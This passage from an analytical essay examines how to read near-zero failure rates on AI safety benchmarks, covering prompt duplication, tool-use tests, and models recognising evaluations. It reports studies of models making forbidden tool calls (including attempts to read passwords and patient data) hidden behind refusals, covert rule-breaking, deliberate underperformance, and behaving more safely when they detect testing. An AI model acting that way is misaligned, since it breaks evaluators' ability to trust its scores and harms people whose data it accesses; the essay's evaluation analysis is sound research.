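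All the calculations for fixed sets of prompts assume independence, which real sets often violate. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench were near-duplicates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a near-copy too, so the second reply adds little information. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by

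1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average size of a group of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. These values are only illustrative, because similar wording doesn't reveal how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

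Sampling several responses to each prompt can cause the same confusion. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. As Kaur points out, readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

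### From a test score to ordinary use

Most safety benchmark results are hard to translate into risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a binary rate, such as the proportion of replies that passed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A failure rate of up to 0.57% might be tolerable for rude jokes but not for working instructions for a weapon.

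The number of failures in use also depends on how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of a given kind of request that a model doesn't refuse by that kind's share of real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. With each kind's estimated frequency in a large collection of real conversations, the formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 for hateful or toxic content. The second estimate is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ by less than 3 percentage points.

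This formula assumes that the model responds to real requests as it does to the benchmark's. Golchin and Wetter show that scores on public sets of harmful requests depend partly on overtly alarming wording. These scores can therefore overstate how reliably a model will refuse harmful requests in ordinary language. Kaur adds that a clean result places no limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think that the test represents use. For example, a model might fail mainly in a language that many of its users speak but the test leaves out.

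Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because their designers wanted to imitate people seeking harmful help, who are a small minority of users. There seems to be no large public collection of requests from such people to compare the benchmarks with.

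Benchmark designers also tend to test for problems they already know about. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) did this, and only 72 stated which risks they left out.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

A refusal in chat is some evidence that a model will act safely when it has tools, but not enough to rely on. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in plain chat and on matching versions with simulated tools, such as one for placing a trade. A program checked each tool call for forbidden features, such as a missing approval.

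The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call, depending on whether it had refused the matching request in chat. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, refused in chat | Unsafe call, not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
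| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it had refused in chat, so the refusals carried over to some extent. But the chat refusal rate did not reliably predict differences between models. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls as Llama on the requests each had refused.

Command R's rate of unsafe tool calls is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. A rate near the floor can therefore reflect infrequent tool use.

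The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adding tools. The versions with tools were also worded differently, explicitly asking the model to use them. A model that refuses inconsistently would also have switched between refusing and complying on some requests in a second plain chat, which Gupta and colleagues didn't run. None of the models was near the ceiling in chat, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would behave with tools.

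Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for conversations in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools and requests for data that the models shouldn't access, such as patient records. Even when the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorised, 219 conversations, or about 5%, contained a forbidden call followed by a refusal. A test that scored only the final message would have counted all 219 as safe.

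The share of refusals that concealed a forbidden call varied with the model and the prompt. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came after a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. With the safety prompt, the figures ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think this makes it hard to explain the calls as exploration. But a model that opens a file, finds personal data in it and declines to pass it on would also make one call and then refuse. By definition, the final message in these cases revealed none of the personal data the researchers had planted. Opening the file may still break the law in a hospital, so the calls matter even without harmful intent.

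With no added safety instruction, Claude made no forbidden calls in 80% of conversations, compared with 21 to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools, because it called none in 74% of conversations. Among conversations with at least one tool call, each model avoided forbidden calls in 11 to 24%. That comparison seems unfair to Claude, because calling no tools is the right response when a user asks for forbidden data, and leaving out those conversations removes most of Claude's successes. Measuring how often Claude still used its tools for legitimate requests would help to distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to act.

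### Recognising a test

A model could also reach the floor because it detects that it is being tested and responds more cautiously than it would to real users. Its score would then be accurate for the test but overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

Adding prompts of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. If a model decides "this is a test, so I should refuse", that one decision could determine all 520 replies. The replies would then no longer be independent evidence, and Kaur argues that together they can't provide more evidence than that decision does. Trying the test first on a model known to be unsafe wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the new model might recognise the test when the unsafe one didn't.

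The best-known evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this and more when they weren't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

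That experiment supports a causal effect on hidden rule-breaking by models acting as agents. Recognising a test may matter less for refusals of blatantly harmful requests, because a request for help with a murder looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a user, and there is good reason to refuse either way.

Three experiments from 2026, described in earlier sections, bear on whether recognising a test makes a model more careful, but they don't settle it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found clear causal evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on monitoring, but they had first trained the model in ways that made this more likely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models both that they were being evaluated and that they should act with maximum caution, so the extra caution may have had nothing to do with the evaluation. The original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers even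 when no user claimed to be grading it, so that experiment couldn't have shown an increase in caution.

There is also some evidence that suspicion doesn't always make a model safer. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's conversations, Claude reasoned that the prompt was an attempt to manipulate it and that it shouldn't help to bypass security. It then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary. A keyword search classified 87% of Claude's unsafe conversations as cases where it recognised a risk and then went ahead, although the researchers didn't check how accurate the search was. Recognising an attack isn't the same as recognising a test, but in these cases suspicion wasn't enough to prevent unsafe behaviour.

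For an ordinary refusal benchmark, the most useful experiment would keep the requests the same and remove only the signs that they are part of a test. If harmful compliance stayed near zero, the model recognising the test would be an unlikely explanation for the low rate.

### The case for reading a floor as success

Researchers who compare models want scores to vary, but a developer wants every score on clearly harmful requests to be near the limit, because a model that reliably refuses them should score there. If every model did, the benchmark would be useless for ranking them, but the result would still be good news for anyone worried about those requests.

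Such a test is also still useful as a minimum standard. Some current models don't meet it, as the control prompts in RefusalBench showed. The test can detect a decline between versions too. If a new release fails on 15 of 520 prompts that the previous version refused, and refuses everything else, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value below 0.0001.

Before calling a near-zero rate of unsafe replies a success, evaluators should try a few harmless requests and read the replies, to check that the model isn't refusing indiscriminately or too incompetent to comply. Doubts remain about whether the model recognised the test and how it would handle requests outside it, but these apply to good scores generally and aren't a reason to prefer a model that fails.

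Harder prompts and the other remedies for saturated tests are for comparing models or measuring the effect of a change. A developer who only wants to know whether a model meets the minimum standard may not need them.

### Claims that a floor supports

The table assumes that a model gave no harmful replies to 520 roughly independent harmful requests, and that it didn't recognise the test and behave differently as a result.

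| Claim | Supported? | Reason, or further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom fails on requests like these | Yes | The 95% upper bound is 0.57% |
| It fails on fewer than one in 10,000 such requests | No | About 30,000 independent prompts without a failure |
| A warning would prevent few harmful replies to such requests | Yes | At most 5.7 per 1,000, because a warning can't prevent more than the model would give |
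| The model ignores warnings | No | Tests on requests that the model refuses only some of the time |
| It is safer than another model with a similar score | No | Many more prompts, or harder ones |
| It can tell harmful requests from harmless ones | No | Matched harmless requests |
| It is safe with tools, in other languages or in long conversations | No | Tests in those settings |

Rankings near the floor are particularly unreliable. If one model failed on five prompts and the other on none, the difference would not be significant in the exact McNemar test. Kaur calculates that when two models have true failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, testing each separately on 520 prompts gives only a 23% chance of showing a significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

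The two claims about warnings in the table are easy to confuse. Cartagena and Teixeira's results illustrate this with Claude, which wasn't quite at the ceiling. Their safety prompt raised the share of conversations without a forbidden call from 80% to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Across all three system prompts, the share varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira take this difference as a sign that Claude's safety comes largely from its training, while GPT-5.2's depends more on the prompt.

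But the safety prompt removed about three-quarters of Claude's unsafe conversations and three-fifths of GPT-5.2's, so Claude didn't respond weakly to it. The prompt that encouraged tool use better supports their view. It lowered Claude's share of safe conversations by only 6 points, from 80% to 74%, although that share could have fallen much further. GPT-5.2's share fell from 31% to 16%, which is also a larger change in odds.

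A null result can also come from how researchers count failures, even when the score has plenty of room to move. Cartagena and Teixeira had software block forbidden calls in some conversations and found no detectable deterrent effect on the models' attempts. But they counted a conversation as unsafe as soon as the model attempted one forbidden call, and the model learned about the blocking only when a call failed. Blocking might therefore have discouraged a second attempt without changing the score.
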